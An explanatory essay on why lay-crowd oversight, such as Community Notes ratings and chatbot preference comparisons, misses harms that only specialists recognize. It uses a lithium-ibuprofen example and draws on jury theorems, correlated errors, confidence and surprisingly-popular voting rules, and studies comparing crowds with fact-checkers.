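# Limits of crowd oversight when harms take specialized knowledge to recognize

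## What is crowd oversight, and which harms can it miss?

Crowd oversight means checking content or an AI system's behavior by combining the judgments of many people not chosen for their expertise. Social media companies use it to find posts that break their rules or mislead readers, and AI developers use it to learn which chatbot answers people prefer. It works poorly when most people in the crowd see nothing wrong with a harmful item.

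People in the crowd flag, rate or compare items. A flag is a user's report that an item may break a rule or cause harm, made for example by tapping "report" under an abusive message. In the Community Notes program on X, formerly Twitter, volunteers rate whether proposed corrections to posts are helpful. A crowd note is a short correction of this kind, which a user writes and which appears under the post if enough other users rate it helpful. Users compare when a chatbot shows them two answers and they choose the better one. Developers collect these choices, called preference comparisons, to train later models.

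The main attraction of crowd oversight is scale. A former contract fact-checker for Facebook, writing in Tech Policy Press, recalled queues of thousands of flagged posts, most of which nobody would review, and cited a count of about 14 completed Facebook checks a day across all the American partners. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reports that there were 439 professional fact-checking projects worldwide in May 2024. Crowds are also cheap. When Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it would drop professional fact-checkers in the United States, America magazine (2025) observed that users would check each other "at very little cost to the platforms."

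Legitimacy is another reason to use crowds. DiResta (2026) writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that she has backed crowd notes since 2022 because they may reach people who would dismiss an official correction or never see one. She also reports that six AI note writers, all run by X, now dominate the program on X, so more of the human contribution may now be in rating notes. Crowds also have local knowledge. Augenstein and colleagues point out that pseudonymous volunteers can cover places where professional fact-checkers lack money or face threats. But the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warned that notes need an engaged contributor base and, ideally, independent media to cite.

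How effective crowd oversight looks depends on what is counted. Meta said in September 2026 that its American program was producing twice as many notes a day as its fact-checkers had produced labels. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had checked since April 2025, and found a note on 3.0% of them. The figure for X was 20.5%. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about a children's vaccine, the health benefits of nicotine pouches and voter fraud in New York. A crowd can therefore write many corrections and still leave out most of what professionals thought worth correcting. We can't tell why from these percentages, and the reason probably differs between the vaccine and election claims.

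### What it takes to see a harm

One post threatens to burn down a named person's house. Another shows the Hollywood sign in flames. A third is a friendly, well-written list of tips for people who take lithium for bipolar disorder, and it recommends a daily ibuprofen for headaches.

When a post threatens someone by name, anyone who can read it recognizes the threat, and the person named recognizes it best. Expert training adds little here, and a large crowd is useful because someone in it will come across the post quickly.

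Fake images of the Hollywood sign burning circulated during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. The student newspaper RubicOnline described how to recognize one of them as fake: the flames moved oddly, the letters had the wrong spacing, and maps of the fire showed that it never reached the sign. A lay rater, meaning a person who judges an item without training in its field, can check all of this in a few minutes.

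The harm in the lithium post is harder to recognize. Ibuprofen can make the kidneys clear lithium more slowly, and lithium can then build up in the blood to a toxic level. Pharmacists learn this, but most other people don't, and nothing in the post would make them suspicious, since both drugs are legitimate, supermarkets sell ibuprofen, and the tone is careful. This is a specialized harm, one that a person without training in the field would usually not recognize from the item itself.

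A search for the two drug names brings up the warning in seconds, but the reader needs a reason to run it. Readers might look up the burning sign because a fire like that would lead the news, but nothing in the lithium post prompts them to search. Other harms are harder to check. If a dose is fine for most people but dangerous with weak kidneys, a layperson might search diligently and still not know what to make of the results. In either case, how visible the harm is depends on who is looking. A pharmacist scrolling past the lithium post sees the problem as fast as everyone else sees the threat. The informed minority is the share of a crowd that has the knowledge to judge an item correctly, and for posts like the lithium one it can be very small.

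Some people who evaluate AI systems already divide the work this way. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests of a health assistant with 18 generalist raters and 15 clinical ones. The generalists scored helpfulness, relevance, personalization and accuracy, but not safety, on the grounds that it needed specialized knowledge. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople read the same AI answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians judged accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople judged whether the answers were easy to understand, actionable and trustworthy. The trust ratings are a little awkward, because laypeople may have little to base them on except how an answer reads.

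### Goods the buyer cannot judge

Economists have studied this problem in ordinary markets. In 1970, Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when buyers find out their quality. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) give clothes as an example of a search good, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine as an example of an experience good, which has to be drunk first. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Repairs are the standard example. If a car runs again, the owner knows the fault is gone. But the owner still can't tell whether the mechanic replaced an engine that only needed adjusting, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*.

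Advice on taking medicines together is a credence good in this sense. The headache goes away, so the lithium tip seems to have worked. If tremor and confusion set in two weeks later, the patient may well blame the illness, or the lithium. Other people will follow the same tip and come to no harm, and some of them will say so in the comments. With a bad restaurant, a crowd learns from its own experience and the rating falls. Here experience teaches it little, or teaches it the wrong thing. (The economists worry mostly about sellers who exploit the buyer's ignorance. The person who wrote the lithium post may be entirely sincere, which makes no difference to the reader's difficulty.)

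There is some evidence that knowledge changes what people accept. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Perhaps doctors turn down operations they don't need, but they may also be healthier or more wary of surgery, so the figure is only suggestive.

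*Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* (Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues, 2016) tests more directly whether patients' ratings of doctors track how good the doctors are. It covers all 614 heart surgeons named in the public report cards of five American states. It compares each surgeon's ratings on public review sites with the share of their patients who died within 30 days of a coronary bypass, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. The correlation was −0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Surgeons in the quarter with the lowest death rates and those in the quarter with the highest both averaged 4.4 stars out of 5.

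The median surgeon had only four reviews, but averaging over the nearly 150 surgeons in each quarter should remove much of the noise in the stars. Noise in the death rates is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because a few deaths can greatly change a single surgeon's figure. McGrath, Priestley and colleagues (2018) avoided death rates in *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians*. They compared 1,142 doctors whom other physicians had named as the best with some 40,000 who were not on that list. They found no overall difference in patients' ratings, though ratings did differ in four specialties, including family medicine and pediatrics. Patients are probably not rating at random. Okike and colleagues suggest that the stars may reflect waiting times and bedside manner, which patients are well able to judge. It is a mistake to read those stars as a measure of surgical skill.

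### Counting what a rater misses

Two numbers describe how accurately a crowd identifies harmful items. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that a rater or system marks as harmful. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves unmarked. Calculating either number requires a reference judgment, usually from experts, to compare with the crowd's verdict.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) provides real figures, although its rater was an AI model, not a crowd. The model labeled 120 AI-written medical answers as safe or unsafe, and the reference judgment was the majority view of physicians. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

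| Physicians' verdict | Rater marked it unsafe | Rater left it unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Safe | 45 | 67 | 112 |

The rater's sensitivity is 8 out of 8, or 100%. Their specificity is 67 out of 112, or about 60%, because they raised 45 false alarms.

A rater who marks no answers as harmful would have perfect specificity and zero sensitivity. That rater would also agree with the physicians on 112 of the 120 answers, or 93%, while the AI rater agrees with them on only 75 answers. When harm is rare, a rater who can't recognize it can still have a high overall agreement rate, so a high rate is weak evidence that a crowd is catching specialized harms.

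Online doctor ratings can also miss poor performance. HealthExec's *Online ratings do not correlate to physician performance* reports a study by Timothy Daskivich and colleagues of 78 specialists on five rating sites. Only 5 to 32 percent of the doctors with low scores on measures such as readmissions and length of stay also had low consumer ratings, so the ratings' sensitivity as a test for poor performance was in that range.

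### Four reasons a crowd can fail

Low sensitivity can have causes other than a lack of knowledge. Raters may disagree about politics or values, they may not bother to look, or some may be trying to rig the result. Teaching them pharmacology would help with none of these problems, so it is useful to know the observable signs of each.

When raters lack the knowledge to recognize a harm, even careful and honest ones tend to make the same mistake, and any disagreement is between people with training and people without it. The clearest test is to give the raters the missing fact, such as that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, and have them judge the post again. If they change their verdicts regardless of their politics, they had misjudged the post because they didn't know the fact.

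Raters can disagree even when all of them are trained. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers to mental health questions, using a shared rubric they had practiced on. They differed most over suicide and self-harm. The differences were consistent, with gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and each psychiatrist's scores reflected a coherent clinical philosophy. In a political dispute, the equivalent of these consistent differences is a split that follows party lines or how the same people voted on earlier items.

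Partisan disagreement probably explains much of why false election claims went without notes on X before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found no note on 93.1% of the false election claims it examined. Some of these claims concerned voter ID laws, which anyone can look up. A note appears on X only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful, and on claims like these they often won't, so it would be a mistake to count the missing notes as a failure of lay knowledge.

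Lack of effort shows up in raters' records. The study behind the table above had to discard one set of ratings from a physician. That reviewer had marked 5.8% of answers unsafe in an earlier round and 87.8% in a later one, gave nearly word-for-word the same rationale on 79 of 90 items, and reported no cut-off answers, while the two colleagues reported 17 and 19. Expertise doesn't help if the rater isn't reading the answers. On a single item, a careless rater can look the same as one who lacks the relevant knowledge, since both leave the lithium post unmarked. Including a plain threat among the items distinguishes them, because a layperson who is paying attention will catch it.

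Augenstein and colleagues warn that coordinated groups may be able to suppress valid notes. Such manipulation shows up in patterns across accounts. To look for it, ISD, a research organization that studies disinformation and extremism, mapped which users agree with each other in their ratings and monitored social media for signs of coordination. The pattern that suggests manipulation is a set of accounts that vote together, often within a short time, on items that have little in common. People who lack the same knowledge can also vote identically, but they have no reason to do so at the same time.

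Sarah Gilbert, writing in MIT Technology Review in January 2025, the month of Meta's announcement, objected that note systems ignore expertise. This seems right about who gets to vote. Platforms check that contributors are genuine users but not what they know, and they give no extra weight to a rating because it comes from a pharmacist. Augenstein and colleagues add that most note writers are unlikely to have the expertise needed for claims about health, science or economics, and that personalized feeds may keep a misleading post away from the users who could correct it.

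The objection is less convincing when applied to the content of the notes. Experts can write them, and volunteers often rely on work that professional fact-checkers have already published, so some expertise enters through the sources. But someone still has to notice the post. If a pharmacist came across the lithium tips and wrote a note citing the drug's leaflet, raters who had seen nothing wrong with the post would decide whether the note was shown.

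## When do more raters help, and when do they make an error more certain?

Showing the pharmacist's note to a hundred more raters helps only if each is more likely than not to judge it correctly. If each is more likely to get it wrong, the extra raters make a wrong majority verdict close to certain. Both results follow from the mathematics of majority voting, which the French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785.

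### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem is about questions with two possible answers, one of them right, such as whether a post is harmful. An odd number of people, *n*, vote and the majority wins. Condorcet assumed that every voter is right with the same probability *p*, and that *p* is above one half. He also assumed that the votes are independent, so that learning that one voter was right gives no information about the next. The probability that the majority is right is then

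$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every *k* large enough for a majority. With three voters and *p* = 0.6, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 such voters, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1.

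The formula also applies to voters who are usually wrong. With *p* = 0.4, eleven voters reach the right verdict about 25% of the time and 101 voters only about 2%.

Someone who sees only the votes can't tell which of these crowds they have. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong. When eleven independent raters all agree, they are right about 99% of the time if *p* is 0.6 and about 1% of the time if it is 0.4. Disagreement is also a poor guide to whether the majority is right. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but there are at least two advisers on each side in 61% of cases.

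The *p* that matters is the one for the specific post being rated. Lay raters' average across all posts may be well above one half, since most posts are harmless and they usually say so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes a voter's general competence, averaged over all questions, from their specific competence in particular circumstances. On the medical answers in the earlier table, raters who mark nothing as harmful have a general competence of 93% but a specific competence of zero on the unsafe answers, so adding more such raters will not catch any of those answers.

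### A crowd in which a few people know

Suppose that a share *q* of the crowd knows the answer and always votes for it. This is the informed minority. Everyone else is right with probability *g*. A rater picked at random is then right with probability

$$p = q + (1-q)\,g$$

A large majority vote succeeds only if this is above one half. Rearranging gives the share of informed raters that the vote needs:

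$$q > \frac{0.5-g}{1-g}$$

The table shows this threshold for several values of *g*. The last column gives the result for 101 independent raters when 20% of the crowd is informed.

| Chance that an uninformed rater is right (*g*) | Informed share needed | Majority of 101 right, if 20% are informed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any above 0% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 44% | under 0.01% |

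At *g* = 0.5, the uninformed raters guess at random, so their votes roughly cancel out and the informed raters decide the result. Any informed minority can be enough, but a small one needs a large crowd. If 2% of raters know the answer, a crowd of 101 gets it right about 58% of the time, and it takes about 10,000 raters to reach 98%.

At *g* = 0.3, uninformed raters lean toward the wrong answer because something about the item misleads them in the same way. Their votes don't cancel out, and adding raters increases the surplus of wrong votes among them. The number of uninformed raters therefore matters less than whether their errors are random.

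For the lithium post, *g* is probably close to zero, because people who have never heard of the interaction leave the post unmarked rather than guess. A majority vote would then flag the post only if nearly half the crowd knew the pharmacology, and no general crowd has that many people who do.

A platform could stop requiring a majority and act whenever, say, 2% of raters mark a post as harmful. This works if at least 2% of raters recognize the harm and fewer than 2% wrongly mark a harmless post. With millions of harmless posts and some careless or hostile raters, the second condition may be hard to meet.

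### Errors that people share

Condorcet's independence assumption can fail even when raters don't copy each other. Two strangers who vote in secret aren't independent if they read the same post with the same background knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that shared evidence and shared ways of thinking usually make voters right or wrong together. Across many posts, their errors are correlated, with nearly everyone right on some posts and nearly everyone wrong on others.

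Correlation puts a ceiling on what extra raters can add. Let *r* be the average correlation between raters, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of right votes among *N* raters:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\,r\bigr)$$

With *r* = 0, the variance in the share of right votes shrinks to zero as *N* grows, which is why the majority becomes reliable. Otherwise the variance never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*r*. Suppose each rater is right 60% of the time (*p* = 0.6) and the correlation between raters' votes is 0.1. Even with a very large number of raters, the share of right votes varies from post to post with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, the share falls below half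 on about a quarter of posts. The majority of a million such raters would therefore be right about 75% of the time, about as often as the majority of eleven independent raters.

The same ceiling can be expressed in effective votes, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information. By a standard formula from survey statistics, *k* raters whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) effective votes, which never exceeds 1/*r*. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine AI models from seven developers. The models answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of equally correlated models could be worth more than about 2.6.

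The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

People did better in Kohli's comparison, with ten human labels worth between 4 and 5.8 effective votes depending on the dataset. These figures are probably too high, though, because the correct answer to each question was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said. A mistake that most people share would therefore count as correct, and this is the kind of mistake that matters for specialized harms.

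Some members of a panel may know the answer and still lose the vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), at least one of 15 AI models picked the right answer on 98.4% of multiple-choice questions, though some of these were presumably lucky guesses. A majority vote of the 15 was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

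Bridging algorithms require agreement between political camps, but that doesn't remove this kind of correlation, because people in both camps are unlikely to have studied pharmacology.

### Two experiments on misleading intuitions

Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, ran an experiment in which American football fans bet more than $20,000 in total against point spreads over a whole season. A point spread takes a set number of points off the favored team's score, and the bettor predicts which team wins after the deduction. The spreads in the experiment put favorites at a disadvantage, but fans still picked favorites more often than underdogs, even when they knew this.

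Feedback didn't correct this bias, which grew as the season went on. Simmons and colleagues suggest that fans explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced relying on intuition. The bias disappeared when the crowd estimated the point difference between the teams instead of choosing a side. So the crowd had useful knowledge that the original question kept them from using. Rewording a question can help in cases like this, but it can't supply a fact that hardly anyone in the crowd knows.

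Giving more weight to confident people helps on ordinary questions. Koriat (2012) tested this approach in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* with psychology students at the University of Haifa. In one study, 39 students judged which of two irregular lines was longer, and 41 others judged which of two shapes had the larger area. Each group saw 40 pairs of lines or shapes, including many that Koriat had deliberately chosen because they fool most people. The students worked alone and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired the students on paper and took the more confident partner's answer each time.

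On items that most students got right, the more confident partner was right 85.9% of the time and the partner with the better overall record 82.5%. On items that most students got wrong, the less confident partner did best, at 31.9%, compared with 26.6% for the partner with the better overall record and 19.9% for the more confident partner.

General-knowledge questions, such as whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, gave a similar pattern. On 13 misleading ones, the students were right only 23% of the time on average. At that rate, a majority of eleven independent students would be right about 2% of the time. Koriat found that students who chose the wrong answer on these questions were more confident than those who chose the right one (70.6% against 65.9%), though the difference was too small to be conclusive.

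Koriat proposes that people feel sure when the clues that come to mind agree, whether or not those clues are reliable. People with similar experience draw on similar clues, so they feel more confident in the answers most people would give. Reassuring details in a harmful post could therefore make many readers confident that it is harmless.

Discussion between raters may not help. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) reports an experiment in which 40 pairs of students judged lines separately and then agreed on a joint answer, and a second that used true-or-false geography questions. Discussion improved accuracy on items where individuals were mostly right. Where they were mostly wrong, it reduced accuracy and left people more confident in the error.

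Koriat discusses some contrary evidence from Trouche and colleagues. In their work on reasoning problems, groups tended to adopt the right answer if one member had it, even when that member was less confident than those who were wrong. But that member has to be able and willing to demonstrate the answer, and the others have to know enough to follow and accept the argument. A pharmacist who can point to a warning in a drug leaflet has a decent chance of persuading the others. The chance is probably lower if the argument depends on how a particular patient's kidneys clear a drug.

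Choosing the least confident person's answer would work on misleading items but make results worse on all the others. The British Psychological Society reports that the psychologist Ralph Hertwig asked whether any cue could show in advance which kind of problem a crowd is facing. Without such a cue, a rule based on confidence will sometimes amplify the error.

### Choosing the answer that is more popular than expected

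Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose that each rater answer the question and, instead of reporting confidence, predict how other people will answer it. Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

Their example is the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a big, famous city in that state. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. They also know how tempting the wrong answer is, so they expect to be outvoted, while the people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The yes vote is therefore lower than people predicted, so the rule selects no.

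Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work with two possible worlds. Suppose that 60% of people would say "yes" in the actual world, where Philadelphia isn't the capital, and 90% would say "yes" in a world where it is. A majority vote would pick "yes" in both worlds. People know these percentages but not which world they are in, so their predictions of the "yes" vote fall between 60% and 90%. The actual "yes" vote is 60%, which is below the average prediction, so "no" gets more votes than predicted and is the surprisingly popular answer.

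They also show that votes and confidence together can't always identify the right answer. They constructed versions of the Philadelphia question and of a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In both, two thirds of people say yes with a confidence of 2/3, and one third say no with a confidence of 5/6. Only their predictions of the vote differ. In the model, the average predicted yes vote is about 81% for Philadelphia and 42% for Columbia. The actual yes vote is lower than predicted for Philadelphia and higher for Columbia, so the rule correctly picks no for the first and yes for the second.

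Across 490 real items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general trivia. In the trivia study, people predicted a fairly even split on most items, so the rule had few opportunities to overturn a majority.

The 490 items also included skin lesions that 25 dermatologists judged and modern artworks that art professionals and students priced. The art results show that a majority vote can fail even among experts. For a work worth 100,000 dollars, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above 30,000 dollars, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned toward a low price, so the vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price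 from 50% to about 25%.

The guarantee that the rule finds the best answer applies to an unlimited crowd of people who reason correctly from what they know and have a good idea of how people would vote if each answer were true. Its members must also have enough evidence between them, because the rule can't recover a fact that none of them knows. Someone could also cheat by predicting a low vote for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with payments that reward honest answers.

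Specialized harms would be a harder test of the rule than state capitals were. Suppose 2% of raters recognize the danger in the lithium post and mark it as harmful. If everyone accurately predicts that almost nobody will, "harmful" is surprisingly popular and the rule gives the right verdict. But Prelec and colleagues expect that people who find the prediction difficult will tend to guess an even split. If one rater in ten does this, the average prediction for "harmful" is at least 5%, and the 2% who are right are overruled again. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the average prediction for a harmless post is 0.5%, a few raters who press the wrong button could make "harmful" the surprisingly popular answer.

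### Estimating who is reliable

Another approach is to give more weight to reliable raters. Identifying them is simple when the correct answers are known, but platforms often don't have those answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows who is right.

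The method usually starts by treating the majority's answer to each item as probably correct. It compares each rater with those answers to estimate how often the rater makes each kind of error, then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to raters with low error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. This can work very well against raters who click at random, because their answers don't match anyone else's.

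Adding raters works badly when most of the crowd shares an error. Suppose nine lay raters and two pharmacists judge 100 posts. Ten posts contain plain threats, which all eleven raters mark. Another ten recommend dangerous drug combinations, which only the pharmacists mark. The other 80 are harmless, and no one marks them.

The majority labels the threats harmful and the other 90 posts harmless. Judged by those labels, the lay raters made no errors, while the pharmacists raised false alarms on 10 of the 90 posts labeled harmless, or 11%. The method then gives the lay raters more weight when it re-estimates the answers, gets the same labels, and stops. The two pharmacists get the worst scores, although they were the only raters who judged all 100 posts correctly.

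The cause is an assumption that raters make their errors independently once the true answer is fixed. If that were so, nine people would be very unlikely to miss the same ten posts, and the disagreement would be much more likely to come from two overcautious pharmacists.

Kohli found a mild version of this with the nine AI models. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of the sentence questions, slightly less than the 72.0% for plain majority vote. On another dataset it did slightly better than the majority, at 89.5% against 88.7%. Even weighting each model's vote by its accuracy on questions with known answers raised the majority's score on the sentence questions only from 72.0% to 72.2%. But the nine models had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%, so weighting could make little difference.

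Questions with known answers could help much more when the raters include two pharmacists among nine laypeople. The questions would have to come from the right field, with answers from someone who knows it. If a platform tested its raters on obvious threats, the pharmacists would look no more reliable than everyone else.

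## How closely do lay crowds match experts when they judge claims?

Questions with known answers can also show how accurate a whole crowd is. Several research teams have asked laypeople and professional fact-checkers to judge the same news articles, then compared their verdicts. These conditions favor the crowd because raters are asked for a verdict and don't have to notice a problem while scrolling.

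### Headlines

The most encouraging result comes from *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021). Facebook supplied links that its software had picked out as popular, related to health or civic topics, or likely to mislead. From these, the researchers used 207 articles that made a factual claim in the headline or opening sentence. They hired 1,128 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read the headlines and opening sentences of 20 articles and rated their accuracy, taking about 36 seconds per article. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles online.

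The three fact-checkers often disagreed, and all chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49.3% of the articles. Their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, which Allen and colleagues used as the benchmark for the crowd. When raters also saw the publisher's name, the average score of a politically balanced group of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score, not significantly different from the benchmark. With 22 raters, the correlation was 0.66, significantly above the benchmark.

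This comparison flatters the crowd, as Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with one colleague at a time. An average is easier to predict than one person's score, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If the fact-checkers' scores all vary by about the same amount, the crowd's correlation with a single fact-checker is roughly

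$$0.66 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + 2 \times 0.62}{3}} \approx 0.57$$

The crowd did slightly worse than one fact-checker. That is still impressive, since each rater read for only half a minute and ten raters cost about 90 cents per article. Individual raters often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well.

The crowd had more trouble with articles that divided the fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues calculated how often 26 raters would score a random true article above a random article that most fact-checkers had not called true. They would do so 90% to 92% of the time for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and 74% to 78% of the time for the rest. The pattern would be different for harms that take specialized knowledge to recognize, because the experts would all agree and most laypeople would be wrong. These headlines probably included few such cases, since Allen and colleagues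 describe them as mostly implausible.

Raters who knew more about politics agreed more with the fact-checkers. Using only the more knowledgeable half roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the benchmark, but it didn't significantly improve a crowd of 26. One would expect this if the less knowledgeable raters' errors were mostly random and canceled out. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) review this research in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* and reach a similarly favorable view of crowds.

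### New stories from unreliable sites

Crowds did worse in *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021). On each of 39 days, the researchers took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear leaning. About 90 American adults and several fact-checkers from major news outlets judged each article within 72 hours of publication, often before anyone had published a fact-check. The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct.

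*A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) compares lay crowds with fact-checkers. A single fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. Simple counts of the crowd's votes matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, or 64% when the crowd included only people with high political knowledge. The best machine-learning methods for combining the votes reached 68%, against 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles. Sanderson and Tucker expect that the fact-checkers, who did only internet research, would have agreed more often if they had also called original sources.

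Resnick and colleagues tried to find out why the two studies disagreed. They took 368 articles from the two studies and collected 54 lay ratings of each article in every version of the task, split equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Four journalists also rated the articles. The researchers left out one journalist and compared how well the lay raters and the remaining journalists predicted that journalist's ratings. When lay raters read the full article but did no research, a group of about eight predicted the ratings as well as one journalist did, but even 54 did not do as well as two journalists.

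Resnick and colleagues got similar results on both sets of articles, which counts against Sanderson and Tucker's earlier suggestion that the choice of articles might explain much of the conflict. Chance may explain some of it, since Resnick and colleagues calculate that with only 135 articles, a true accuracy of 65% could easily be measured as anything from 57% to 73%. Timing may also matter, because Resnick's raters saw the articles weeks or months after publication, when corrections could have appeared.

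When raters did no research, about four liberals together predicted a journalist's ratings as well as another journalist did, but 18 conservatives were not enough to do so. Resnick and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that members of the same group share. We can't tell from the ratings whether those errors came from missing knowledge or political bias. Conservatives may have known less about these stories, or the journalists may have shared the liberals' leanings.

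### Posts that users chose to check

*Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (Saeed, Traub and colleagues, 2022) examines Birdwatch, the pilot program that became Community Notes. Birdwatch users chose which tweets to check and labeled each one misleading or not. The researchers matched 2,208 of these tweets to claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. The fact-checkers had reached a clear verdict on 1,793 of them.

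| Fact-checkers' verdict | Most notes said misleading | Most notes said not misleading | Tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not credible | 1,476 | 62 | 55 | 1,593 |
| Credible or mostly credible | 170 | 16 | 14 | 200 |

The crowd agreed with the professionals on 1,492 tweets, or 83%. It flagged 93% of the tweets the professionals judged misleading (sensitivity), but cleared only 8% of the tweets they judged not misleading (specificity). Calling every tweet misleading would have produced 89% agreement.

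The 8% figure probably overstates the problem. Users mostly wrote notes about tweets they already suspected, and the note and the fact-check sometimes addressed different questions. For example, President Biden once joked that he came to the Senate 120 years ago. Fact-checkers confirmed that he had said it, while a Birdwatch user marked a tweet about it as misleading for taking the joke seriously. Most tweets also had only one or two notes, so "crowd" is a loose term here.

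Of the tweets on which note writers split evenly, 48.3% were about politics or COVID-19. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain some of the splits over political tweets. When one note cited the Associated Press and the fact-checking site PolitiFact to confirm that Biden was president, 12 of 14 raters called those sources unreliable. Saeed and colleagues suspect that partisan users were trying to game the system.

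Most of the matched tweets repeated claims that professionals had checked before the tweet appeared. Only 129 of the 2,208 had a Birdwatch note before the professional check came out. The crowd's high sensitivity may therefore be partly due to how easily users could look up the professionals' answers.

### Does searching help?

Searching online can also mislead people. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments run between late 2019 and late 2021. In the first, 3,006 Americans judged articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a random group of them to search online before judging. This encouragement made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of about a fifth.

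In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% switched to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed it switched the other way. A third experiment used the same articles three to six months later and found an effect of similar size, so allowing time for corrections to appear didn't remove the effect.

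The fifth experiment recorded people's Google searches and the results. Searching increased belief in false articles among people whose results included many unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" due to lockdowns and vaccine mandates. At least one unreliable site appeared in the results for 63% of searches that included this phrase, compared with none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered". People who pasted in a headline or link also got worse results, and people with low digital literacy did this more often. The researchers didn't assign search terms at random, so differences between the people searching may explain part of the pattern.

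Readers of the lithium post could have the same problem if they searched for its general headache advice instead of the two drug names, because they might find only more reassuring tips.

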